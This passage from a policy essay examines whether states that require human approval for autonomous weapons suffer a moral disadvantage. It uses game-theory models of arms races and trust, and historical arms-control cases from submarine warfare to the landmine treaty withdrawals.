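Mistakes could start or widen a war. Kendall himself notes that an autonomous air-defence system can attack a civilian airliner. In a war game that the RAND Corporation published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. We can't judge from one game with invented forces how likely this is. But if firing a few seconds sooner draws an army into a war with a neighbour it had no quarrel with, the harm far outweighs the advantage.

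People also make terrible mistakes. Heller, like Ronald Arkin, thinks machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. He argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, thinks rationally and never panics. If he is right, requiring human approval will one day lead to avoidable deaths as well as delays. But this is a forecast, and the errors of today's machines still reduce the advantage they offer.

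### How far the premise holds

The third premise of the claim about moral disadvantage was that states lose military advantage by holding back. This is true for defence against fast missiles, but the restrained states don't hold back there. Requiring human approval loses them almost no advantage against refineries, bridges and other fixed targets, and usually little for small drones near the front.

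The premise looks strongest for moving targets far behind the front and for large groups of drones that attack at once. Requiring human approval could sacrifice a lot of military advantage in these missions, which may become more common as jamming spreads and drones get cheaper. But the evidence is thin. Bondar's hit rates are the best figures available, and they mostly measure the benefit of good steering after a human has chosen the target, so it is a mistake to quote them as the military advantage lost to moral restraint.

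How much military advantage a state gives up by requiring human approval also depends on how quickly it can drop the requirement. In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, an excerpt from his book, Kendall (2026) describes human approval as essentially a switch that software could easily close by itself, and argues that this would make a ban impossible to enforce. It also means that a cautious state can build nearly the whole weapon, keep a person at the switch, and remove that person later if a war goes badly. Its soldiers would then have hardly practised using the weapon without human approval, perhaps while facing an enemy who had done so for months, and its engineers would know less about how the weapon fails in that mode. This would put the state at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than having no such weapon, and careful testing in peacetime could reduce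 it further.

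## What does game theory predict when only one side feels a moral cost?

A state with moral objections to autonomous weapons may still build them to avoid losing military advantage. Whether it does depends partly on what its rivals do and what it expects them to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices, in which each side's result depends on the other's decision. The two combatants in Brecher and colleagues' game had the same preferences, so examining the claim about moral disadvantage requires a game in which the two sides' preferences differ.

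### Two states and one weapon

In this illustration with made-up numbers, two rival states each choose whether to develop a weapon that attacks people without human approval. A payoff is a score for how good an outcome is for a state, leaving morality aside for now. If neither develops the weapon, each gets a payoff of 3. If both develop it, each gets 2, because neither gains an advantage and both have paid for a weapon that might go wrong. If only one develops it, that state gets 4 and the other gets 0.

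Developing is better for each state whatever its rival does. It gives 4 instead of 3 if the rival restrains, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival develops. Both states therefore develop and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, but both are worse off if they both betray than if they both keep quiet. When both states develop, neither can do better by changing only its own choice, which makes this outcome a Nash equilibrium.

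Neither state has any scruples here, and both race. A race is therefore not evidence that the states in it differ morally.

### Adding a moral cost

Now suppose that one of the states thinks the weapon is wrong. It loses an amount *m*, its moral cost, whenever it develops the weapon, whatever the rival does. Its payoffs become:

| | Rival restrains | Rival develops |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3 | 0 |
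| State develops | 4 − *m* | 2 − *m* |

This simplifies a moral objection by treating it as something a large enough benefit could outweigh. Someone who believes that a machine must never choose whom to kill would refuse whatever the benefit, so for that person *m* is enormous.

If a state is sure its rival will restrain, it gets 3 from restraining and 4 − *m* from developing, so it restrains if *m* is above 1. If it is sure its rival will develop, it gets 0 from restraining and 2 − *m* from developing, so it restrains only if *m* is above 2. Usually a state isn't sure. If it thinks the rival will restrain with probability *p*, restraining gives it 3*p* on average. Developing gives it (4 − *m*)*p* + (2 − *m*)(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2*p* + 2 − *m*. So it restrains if *p* is greater than 2 − *m*.

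If *m* is below 1, then 2 − *m* is more than 1. No probability is that high, so the state always develops despite its scruples. If *m* is above 2, then 2 − *m* is negative, so the state restrains itself unconditionally, even when it is certain that the rival will develop.

If *m* is between 1 and 2, a state shows restraint only if it trusts its rival enough to do the same, and a state with stronger scruples needs less trust. With *m* at 1.1, it must think the rival is more than 90% likely to show restraint, while with *m* at 1.9, any likelihood above 10% is enough.

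If two states both have a moral cost between 1 and 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, which has two Nash equilibria: both restrain, or both develop. Each state prefers that both restrain, but it will restrain only if it trusts the other to. The game is also called a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag together or a less valuable hare alone.

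Much of what governments have said about autonomous weapons fits this middle range. Both American officials and the states that want a treaty have made holding back conditional on their rivals' restraint. If these governments are sincere, their beliefs about each other matter a great deal.

### Facing a rival with no scruples

The claim about moral disadvantage concerns a rival whose moral cost is 0. That rival always develops the weapons, so a state that knows this sets *p*, the probability that its rival shows restraint, to 0 and shows restraint itself only if its own moral cost, *m*, is above 2.

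| State's moral cost | What happens | State's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both develop | 2 − *m* | 2 |
| Between 1 and 2 | Both develop | 2 − *m* | 2 |
| Above 2 | Only the rival develops | 0 | 4 |

So a moral cost changes the outcome only if it is above 2. A state with *m* = 1.5 develops the weapon and gets 0.5, while its rival gets 2. The two are militarily equal, and their arsenals would look the same to an outsider. The first state is worse off only by its own values, because it has done something it thinks is wrong. This is one way the claim's first premise, that states differ morally, could be true while its second, that the difference affects what they build, is false. This result is consistent with the similar software in Russian and Ukrainian drones, though the similarity doesn't show that either country feels a moral cost.

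A state with *m* at 3 gets 0 while its rival gets 4. General Moore and others worry about this disadvantage, and in this version of the game they are right to expect it. But the state still prefers being weaker to developing the weapons, which would have given it −1 by its own values.

With these payoffs, a state that faces an unscrupulous rival either gives up its limits or falls behind, as the fourth premise predicts. This holds only if the state is right about its rival and the payoff for restraining alone is as low as 0.

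### How a false belief can start a race

Suppose both states have a moral cost of 1.5. Each would restrain if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to restrain. But each thinks there is a 60% chance the other feels no moral cost, so it puts the chance of restraint at 40% at most. At 40%, restraining would give it 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 on average, and developing would give it 2 × 0.4 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.3. Both states therefore develop, and each gets 0.5 instead of the 3 it would get if both restrained.

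The two states had identical scruples, strong enough that both would have held back if each had known about the other's. The belief that the other side probably didn't share them was enough to start the race. Each government now sees its rival building the weapon, which seems to confirm that belief.

Political scientists call this a security dilemma. States that only want to be safe arm out of fear, their rivals take fright and arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the standard model. In it, a player is either "normal" and prefers peace if the other side is peaceful, or "bad" and always chooses conflict. A normal player gets 1 from peace and 0 from conflict. It gets *g* if it strikes a peaceful opponent and loses *l* if it is peaceful and the opponent strikes, where *g* is less than 1 and *l* is more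 than 0. Rescaled to these units, the example here has *g* = 2/(1 + *m*) and *l* = (2 − *m*)/(1 + *m*). Both conditions then hold exactly when *m* is between 1 and 2, so a state with moderate scruples is a normal player and a state with none is a bad one.

In this model, mistrust on one side is enough to make both states develop the weapons. Suppose state A is certain that state B shares its scruples, but knows that B distrusts it. A therefore expects B to develop the weapons out of fear. If B does, A gets 0 by restraining and 0.5 by developing, so A develops them too. A government can therefore be right about its rival's morals and still have to race because the rival distrusts it.

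Once the race has started, neither government should infer much about its rival's scruples from the fact that the rival developed the weapon, because a scrupulous but frightened rival would have developed it just as an unscrupulous one would. A government that doesn't realise how threatening it looks will probably conclude that its rival never had any scruples. Even if President Trump's June memorandum is right that competitors lack oversight, the reason could be either that they have no scruples or that they assume Americans have none.

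The political scientist Andrew Kydd, who developed the formal version of the security dilemma, found that races between two peaceful states should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. This is a serious objection to making too much of such races. In the example, if 60% of states really have no scruples and the other 40% have a moral cost of 1.5, every pair of states races, but both are scrupulous in only 16% of the pairs (0.4 × 0.4), so most of the fear is justified. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that when states interact over a long time, conflicts between peaceful states can be much more common, even if states very rarely misread each other.

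Kydd's argument also assumes that governments' beliefs about their rivals are roughly right on average. That is doubtful for autonomous weapons, given how little evidence American officials have offered about their rivals' morals. The officials' mistrust may still be accurate, but their confidence in it is not a good reason to think so.

### Can a state show that it has scruples?

A state can't show that it feels a moral cost just by making speeches. A state that feels none also wants its rival to restrain itself, because it then gets 4 instead of 2, so it has reason to make the same speeches. As this predicts, nearly every government says it supports human control.

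An expensive gesture can be more convincing. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) shows that states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In an extended version of the example, each state can make a gesture before choosing, such as destroying its prototypes at a loss. Scrupulous states then show restraint only if both sides have made the gesture. As before, each state thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is scrupulous.

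For a state with *m* at 1.5, mutual reassurance would raise the payoff from 0.5 to 3, a gain of 2.5. If a reassuring gesture has a 40% chance of success, it is worth making as long as it lowers the state's payoff by less than 1. A state with no scruples could make the same gesture to persuade its rival to hold back, then develop the weapons itself. That would raise its payoff from 2 to 4, a gain of 2, so the gesture is worth at most 0.8 to it. If making the gesture lowers a state's payoff by 0.9, only scrupulous states will make it, and each can believe the other. Both then hold back and end up with 2.1 (3 minus 0.9), compared with 0.5 from racing.

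A gesture reassures a rival only if the sacrifice falls within a narrow range. If it lowers a state's payoff by 0.7, an insincere state would make it too, and if it lowers the payoff by 1.1, even a sincere state would not. Real governments don't know these numbers for themselves, let alone for their rivals. Reassurance can still succeed, and Kydd later used the example of Mikhail Gorbachev, whose unilateral steps to pull back from Europe in the late 1980s eventually persuaded very suspicious Western observers that the Soviet Union no longer wanted to expand. But there has been little research on how often such reassurance succeeds between states, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) noted when they set out to test Kydd's model in laboratory experiments.

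A gesture also shows only what a government wants now. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They point out that most models of signalling assume a state's preferences are fixed, when a new government may want something else. They call this the type shift problem, and it applies equally to autonomous weapons. After the American reversal in the UN votes, a rival would be unwise to assume American moral costs will be the same in ten years.

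Patell and Guest also doubt that public promises would constrain a government much, because American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Inspections and other verification could provide some trust without depending on promises or morals.

### If restraining alone were less costly

The result changes if a state that restrains while its rival develops gets 1 instead of 0 and the other payoffs stay the same. If the rival develops, a state with a moral cost of 1.5 gets 1 by restraining and 0.5 by developing. If the rival restrains, it gets 3 by restraining and 2.5 by developing. It does better by restraining in both cases, so the two mistrustful states from before no longer race.

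The state's trust in its rival no longer affects its choice. Restraining now gives 3*p* + 1 − *p*, or 2*p* + 1, and developing still gives 2*p* + 2 − *m*. The 2*p* cancels out, so the state restrains if *m* is above 1. Against a rival with no scruples, it still ends up behind, with 1 against the rival's 4, but that outcome is no longer bad enough to make it abandon its scruples.

The effect of a moral cost depends on how it compares with two gains. One is the gain from developing when the rival restrains, which is 4 − 3 = 1 in the example, and the other is the gain from developing when the rival also develops, which was originally 2 − 0 = 2. A state restrains whatever its rival does if the moral cost exceeds both gains, and develops regardless if the cost is below both. If the cost falls between them, the state's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Trust matters only in this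 middle range, and only when the gain from matching an armed rival is the larger of the two, because the state then restrains only if it expects its rival to do the same. If the gain from exploiting a restrained rival is larger, a state in the middle range develops only if it expects its rival to restrain, which makes the game what theorists call chicken.

The size of the military disadvantage from requiring human approval is therefore very important. If the disadvantage is small, as it seems to be in many missions, moderate scruples are enough to keep a state from developing the weapon, and arguments about the rival's character are mostly irrelevant. A state can also reduce the disadvantage by itself. It can buy better defences or cable-guided drones that resist jamming, or build a weapon that could work without human approval but still require it. These steps are much easier than changing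 what a hostile government believes.

### Published models of the AI race

Most recent models are about a race to build extremely powerful AI, which could be catastrophic for both winner and loser. The stakes are lower with autonomous weapons, and the first state to have them does not go on to dominate all the others. But the models are still useful for comparison because they include non-financial drawbacks of development.

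*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each choose how careful to be. Caution slows a team down, but the less careful the winner was, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks.

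With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero, but with five teams at that level of enmity it is 60%. If the two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team takes more risks when it knows a rival is close behind. This result isn't an argument against building trust, since the teams learn only about each other's capabilities, not their intentions.

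Teams in this model care about who wins and have no moral objection to the means. They all share the same level of enmity, so the model can't represent a scrupulous state facing an unscrupulous one. But a state that believes its rival has no morals would presumably see the rival's victory as worse, which is what higher enmity means. If so, both sides would take more risks, which for autonomous weapons might mean less testing and less human control.

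*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of development. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning falls from one half to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and an assurance game if it is smaller. For example, if winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2 and the slower country has a 25% chance of winning, the dividing line is *c* = 2.

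A cost above that line therefore makes restraint possible, much as a moral cost above 1 does. But the cost in the RAND model falls on both countries if either accelerates, while a moral cost falls only on the state that does what it thinks is wrong. A country whose rival is already accelerating will incur the shared cost anyway, so it may as well accelerate too.

If the earlier example has a shared cost *c* instead of a moral one, the state restrains only if *p* is greater than 2/(1 + *c*), which is 50% for a cost of 3 and 20% for a cost of 9. The state needs less trust as the danger grows, but it always needs some. Only a cost that the state can avoid by restraining alone, such as a moral cost, makes its restraint unconditional in this example. So an argument that autonomous weapons are dangerous for everyone could make states willing to restrain together, but in a game like this it wouldn't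 persuade a state to go first.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma, to superintelligence. It argues that a race would risk war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and the end of liberal democracy in the winning country, so each state would rather hold back if it believed others would. Like the shared cost in the example, the dangers it describes lower the amount of trust that states need, and it concludes that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. The argument is much less convincing for autonomous weapons, because the advantage of mutual restraint over a race is probably far smaller, so states would need more trust. The paper itself suggests that separate agreements may suit narrower systems such as military drones.

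One model does include a case where one side pauses and the other races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a leader and a laggard that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The outcome depends on how bad they think losing control of it would be. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, the model's thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of winning safely. Below 1.6 both race, above 8.9 both pause, and in between each pauses only if it expects the other to. These thresholds have the same function as 1 and 2 in the example here. Although both states share the danger, one may pause whatever the other does, because catastrophe depends on how careful the winner is and a state that pauses may still win.

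If one state is far enough ahead, it may pause while the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader pauses because it can probably win safely anyway, and the laggard takes the risk because it has no other way to catch up. The leader would look responsible and the laggard reckless, although in the model both care equally about catastrophe. Differences in restraint between real states could likewise come from their positions in the race.

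Only one of these recent works has a scenario about autonomous weapons, and its purpose is to test AI models. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses over 1,500 stories that a language model wrote to fit standard games. In one of them, a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous strike drones or accelerate their development, and the minister's best outcome is to accelerate alone. The researchers chose the game before the model wrote the story, so the story is not evidence that real defence ministers are in that position. The risks that they classified as strategic fitted about three different games on average, which suggests that the choice of game depends heavily on the storyteller. They also left out games in which the players differ, and the claim about moral disadvantage requires a game of that kind.

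Other models also predict a race because of what they assume states want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone always loses security under this formula, because the formula has no term for anything a state might think wrong. Security may be most of what governments care about, but we can't use a model that leaves out morality to predict the effects of moral differences. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) goes some way towards adding other concerns. It extends a series of racing games to include shared risks that build up over time, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

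### Many states, repeated choices and poor observation

Real states usually have more than one rival. Suppose a state with *m* at 1.5 restrains only if it is more than 50% sure that every rival will restrain, because a single armed rival could leave it at a disadvantage. If each rival is 90% likely to restrain, independently of the others, the state restrains when it has one rival and still does when it has six (a 53% chance that all of them restrain), but it develops when it has seven (48%). This example probably exaggerates the problem, since a government worries mainly about the few countries it might fight.

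States also make this choice repeatedly, which can make restraint easier. In the earlier example of two states with no scruples, each might restrain as long as the other does, but develop forever once the other has developed. A state that develops first gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round. So it restrains if it expects the rivalry to last for more than one further round on average. Fear of retaliation can therefore restrain both states even though neither has scruples. As Abraham and colleagues point out, this fails if both know which round is the last. Neither can punish the other for developing in that round, so both will develop then, which removes the reason to restrain in the round before, and so on back to the first. Restraint also fails if a state expects to win a war before its rival can respond.

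Repetition also changes which scruples are an advantage. A state with *m* at 1.5 can credibly threaten to match an unscrupulous rival, because developing is its best reply to a rival that develops. That threat can keep the rival restrained, and both get 3 every round. A state with *m* above 2 would rather stay unarmed, so it can't credibly threaten to retaliate forever, and a rival that understands this will develop and get 4 every round. The very scrupulous state might arm itself for a while to make the rival return to restraint, or retaliate with sanctions instead. But a state whose objection is absolute can't use the weapon itself as a threat. In this version of the game, moral restraint is a disadvantage mainly when rivals know that it's unconditional.

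Autonomy also comes in degrees, but nearly all the models include only two options. A government decides separately about missile defence, radar hunting, attacks on vehicles and attacks on people, each with its own payoffs and moral cost. A state with perfectly consistent morals could let machines shoot down missiles by themselves but require human approval for killing people, which is roughly what the United States seems to do now. Such a policy isn't hypocritical, and using automatic missile defence doesn't mean the state has begun to give up a moral limit. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a middle option to their own model, in which a state continues development with more attention to safety.

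Poor observation may be the most important omission, because whether a weapon waits for human approval can depend on a software setting that outsiders can't see. Suppose two states restrain each other by threatening permanent retaliation, and each year there is a 5% chance that one of them mistakes the other's restraint for development. After 14 years, it's more likely than not that such a mistake has started a race. More forgiving strategies would reduce this risk but make cheating more tempting.

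Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that states eventually return to cooperation if misperceptions are public, meaning that both sides know about them, but that private misperceptions can trap states in conflict. If a state doesn't know that its rival has misread its actions, the rival's response looks like an unprovoked attack on the arrangement, and the state concludes that the rival was never sincere. They describe something similar in the dispute over Taiwan. In 2022 the American defence secretary said that his country's policy hadn't changed and that China's seemed to have, while his Chinese counterpart blamed Taiwanese separatists and outside forces for changing the status quo. With autonomous weapons, a government that has kept a person in control would find it hard to prove this, even to a rival that wanted to believe it.

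## What happened when states disagreed about earlier weapons?

Earlier attempts to limit weapons had mixed results. In the Second World War, European armies held large stocks of poison gas but didn't use them on the battlefield. The United States abandoned the rules on submarine warfare within hours of entering the war. More recently, five European countries that border Russia left the treaty against landmines after more than a decade in it. Moral objections played some part in all these agreements, but they rarely seem to have been enough to keep a state from using a weapon it badly needed.

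For each weapon, it helps to know who objected and why, how much military advantage states gave up by showing restraint, whether they could see what their rivals were doing, and whether the restraint lasted.

### Submarines and merchant ships

In 1936 the main naval powers confirmed that a submarine had to follow the same rules as a surface warship. It couldn't sink a merchant ship until the passengers and crew were in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. A lifeboat on the open sea usually didn't count as a place of safety. Britain and the United States had strong moral objections to sinking ships without warning, but the rule also served their interests. Britain imported much of its food by sea, and the right of civilian ships to cross the oceans freely had been a basic principle of American foreign policy since the country's founding, according to HistoryNet's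 *Execute Against Japan*.

Obeying the rule was dangerous because a submarine had to surface, where a merchant ship could ram it, fire at it or report its position by radio. The submarine also had no room for survivors.

About four and a half hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor began, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. He had just met briefly with President Roosevelt, but there is no evidence that they discussed the policy, according to a book review from the Naval Submarine League. The order came so early in the war that it can hardly have been a response to how Japanese submarines treated merchant ships. In the reviewed book, the submarine officer Joel Holwitt also argues that the policy was not just a reaction to Pearl Harbor, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review*.

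*Execute Against Japan* (Wisecup, 2010), another review of Holwitt's book, describes how the rule had conditioned American submarine commanders in peacetime. Many thought they would be personally liable if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning. The commanders then had to fight a kind of war they hadn't trained for. A state that requires human approval for its weapons until war breaks out would have a similar problem.

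American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost. After the war, at Admiral Karl Dönitz's trial for Germany's submarine campaign, the American admiral Chester Nimitz told the court that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. Each side could see what the other was doing, since ships disappeared and survivors talked. The restraint failed because observing it would have made submarines nearly useless against an enemy that depended on shipping.

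### Poison gas

In 1899 most of the great powers promised not to use projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in Belgium and claimed that this was legal because a cylinder is not a projectile. Both sides were soon using gas regularly. The political scientist Richard Price explains in BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* that some defenders of gas argued it was "a more humane method of warfare than bayoneting people". Ronald Arkin similarly argues that autonomous weapons would cause less suffering than older ones.

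The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war. *The Poison Weapons Taboo* notes that the treaty described such weapons as justly condemned by the "general opinion of the civilized world." But the protocol allowed states to keep stockpiles, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so in practice it was mostly a promise not to use gas first. Expectations were low. A few years earlier, delegates at a naval conference in Washington had been almost resigned to chemical warfare, according to the arms control blog The Trench. Italy ratified the protocol but then used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s.

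Nevertheless, neither Germany nor the Allies used gas on European battlefields in the Second World War. The German government murdered Jews and other victims in gas chambers on an enormous scale, so moral scruples can't explain its restraint. Fear of retaliation is a much better explanation. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders reportedly believed the Allies had them too. This false belief about a rival helped to prevent the use of a weapon, whereas the one in the game described earlier started a race.

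States also gave up fairly little by not using gas. It drifts with the wind, masks protect trained soldiers against many types, and an army that contaminates the ground may have to advance across it.

Fear of retaliation doesn't fully explain why states held back, though. Japan could hardly have retaliated against American cities, yet the United States didn't use gas in the bloody battles for the Pacific islands. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that deterrence alone can't explain the non-use of chemical or nuclear weapons and that moral norms also played a significant part. But in 1945 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against the Japanese. The war ended before it was clear whether his proposal would prevail. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, uses this case to argue that a weapons taboo can stop restraining individual leaders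 when it conflicts with another norm, such as a duty to save their own soldiers' lives. Such leaders may come to see breaking the taboo as tragic but necessary.

Since then, states have mostly used gas against enemies who couldn't retaliate with it, as Iraq did against Iran in the 1980s. Iraq denied using it even as the evidence mounted. After the large gas attack in Syria in 2013, Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack had strengthened the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and much of the world reacted with outrage. The denials show that governments considered gas shameful, but they are weaker evidence of restraint. UN investigators later concluded that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017.

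### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. This required little sacrifice because American officials considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that cheap biological weapons would mainly help weaker countries. Public disgust at chemical and biological warfare made the decision more popular but was probably not the main reason for it.

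The convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, joined it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the size of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

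The United States went without biological weapons for two decades while its main rival, the Soviet Union, had them, and it lost nothing as a result. This is the clearest case against the premise that a state that limits its own weapons must either lose or give up those limits. But the United States didn't know how much the Soviet Union was cheating, so nobody can say whether it would have held back if it had known. The United States also had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and no similar substitute exists for a drone that can attack when its radio link fails.

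Mistrust may also have encouraged the Soviet cheating. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist who defected, wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues assumed the American renunciation was a lie. His account may be self-serving, but it is plausible, because a government that is cheating has reason to suspect that others are too.

### Blinding lasers

In 1995 the parties to the CCW, the convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, banned the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. Campaigners, the Red Cross and several governments, notably Sweden, had argued that deliberately blinding soldiers was cruel and unnecessary. The United States was developing laser weapons that could damage eyes and at first resisted a ban. A Chinese company was advertising a blinding laser at arms fairs. The United States and China both accepted the ban and later ratified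 it, as did Russia. There is no well-documented case of an army regularly using the banned weapons since then.

Governments agreed to ban blinding lasers before any army depended on them, and they gave up little. The ban allows lasers that measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily or destroy cameras and other sensors. It even allows for permanent blindness as a side effect of legitimate laser use. An army could abuse that exception, and it would be difficult to prove the attacker's intent from an injured eye. But armies apparently have little reason to do so, since a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot that person instead.

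### Landmines and cluster munitions

Landmines are harder to give up because they are cheap and useful to a country that expects an invasion. Opponents object that mines kill children as well as soldiers and stay in the ground for years after a war. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that banned anti-personnel mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out. They also stayed out of a 2008 treaty that banned most cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that often don't explode until someone touches them.

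Russia's invasion of Ukraine put both treaties under strain. The United States, which belongs to neither, sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and decided in 2024 to send it anti-personnel mines. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munition treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to leave the mine treaty in 2025. The Baltic states completed their withdrawal in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. No other humanitarian disarmament treaty has lost so many members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

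Poland's is the historical case that comes closest to the claim about moral disadvantage. Its government argued that observing humanitarian limits in the face of Russian aggression created a "dangerous military asymmetry", according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a Polish member of parliament, said that Ukraine had slowed the Russian advance in 2022 with almost three million anti-personnel mines. That number needs independent confirmation, partly because Ukraine belonged to the treaty and would have been breaking it by using them. She also argued more generally that any war would bring mines to Polish soil, and that the only question was whether they would all be Russian.

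Poland had destroyed its stockpile of antipersonnel mines by 2016, so it now has to start making them again. Its deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, said Poland would store the mines and lay them only when there was "a realistic threat of Russian aggression", according to The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*.

Poland and the others gave up a limit because of a rival, but their earlier restraint hadn't depended on Russia sharing their scruples. They joined the treaty knowing that Russia was outside it and had plenty of mines, and they stayed in for more than a decade. They left because they came to think a Russian attack was much more likely, which made it more dangerous to do without mines. In terms of the game, their moral objection to mines may have been as strong as before, while the gain from matching an armed rival grew. Norway also borders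 Russia and has stayed in the treaty. Its border with Russia is much shorter and lies in the far north, so its decision may reflect less military need for mines as well as stronger principles.

The treaty has survived in weakened form. *Landmine Monitor*, the campaign's annual report, counted about 162 member states and 35 outside in November 2026, according to an AFP summary carried by the Syrian news agency SANA. *Landmine Monitor* (2025) had counted 166 members and 31 outside, so apparently one country joined and five left. The 2026 edition reports that Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea have used anti-personnel mines, and that the United States may have. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty during the war, a suspension the report calls unlawful. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to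 Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

Stockpiles are easy to hide, but landmines leave evidence in the ground, so the Polish and Finnish governments had no doubt that Russia used them. Seeing what a rival does doesn't keep other states restrained if the rival openly rejects the rule.

### The cases compared

| Weapon | Who objected, and why | Military cost of restraint | Could rivals see violations? | Did restraint last? |
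|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines against merchant ships | Britain and the United States, to protect civilians and trade | Very high | Yes | No, it collapsed in the Second World War |
| Poison gas | Many governments, as uncivilised and cruel | Usually low | Use yes, stockpiles less so | Mostly, except against enemies who couldn't retaliate |
| Biological weapons | The United States and Britain among others, partly because the weapons were unreliable and could spread | Low for a nuclear power | Hardly | Yes for the United States, no for the Soviet Union |
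| Blinding lasers | The Red Cross, campaigners and some governments, as needlessly cruel | Low | Partly, though intent is hard to prove | Yes, so far |
| Anti-personnel mines | Campaigners and mostly smaller powers, because of civilian deaths | High for a state that fears invasion | Yes, once mines are in the ground | For most members, but five left |
| Cluster munitions | Campaigners and mostly smaller powers, because of civilian deaths | Moderate to high | Yes | For most members, but Lithuania left |

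The military advantage that states gave up through restraint explains these outcomes better than any other factor in the table. Restraint mostly lasted where states gave up little and failed or weakened where they gave up a lot. Six cases can't prove a general rule, and judging that advantage in hindsight is risky, because people may assume a weapon was never much use just because nobody used it. Some generals in the 1930s, for example, would have rated gas much more highly.

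Moral disagreement seems to explain less of how states behaved. The Soviet Union and the United States both joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union violated it. The United States objected strongly to Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, then used the same method against Japan in the Second with great success.

### Morrow's data on the laws of war

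The political scientist James Morrow tested explanations of restraint on a much larger set of cases. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), a draft of a later book, covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion in China to the Gulf War of 1991. For every pair of states that fought each other, Morrow and his assistants rated how well each side obeyed the laws of war towards the other in nine areas, including prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing, conduct at sea, and chemical and biological weapons.

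In the 947 cases with enough evidence, states complied fully with the rules in 41%, had a fairly good record in 32%, had a poor one in 21% and ignored the rules almost completely in 6%. The two sides usually behaved alike, with over 90% of opponents within one level of each other on a four-level scale.

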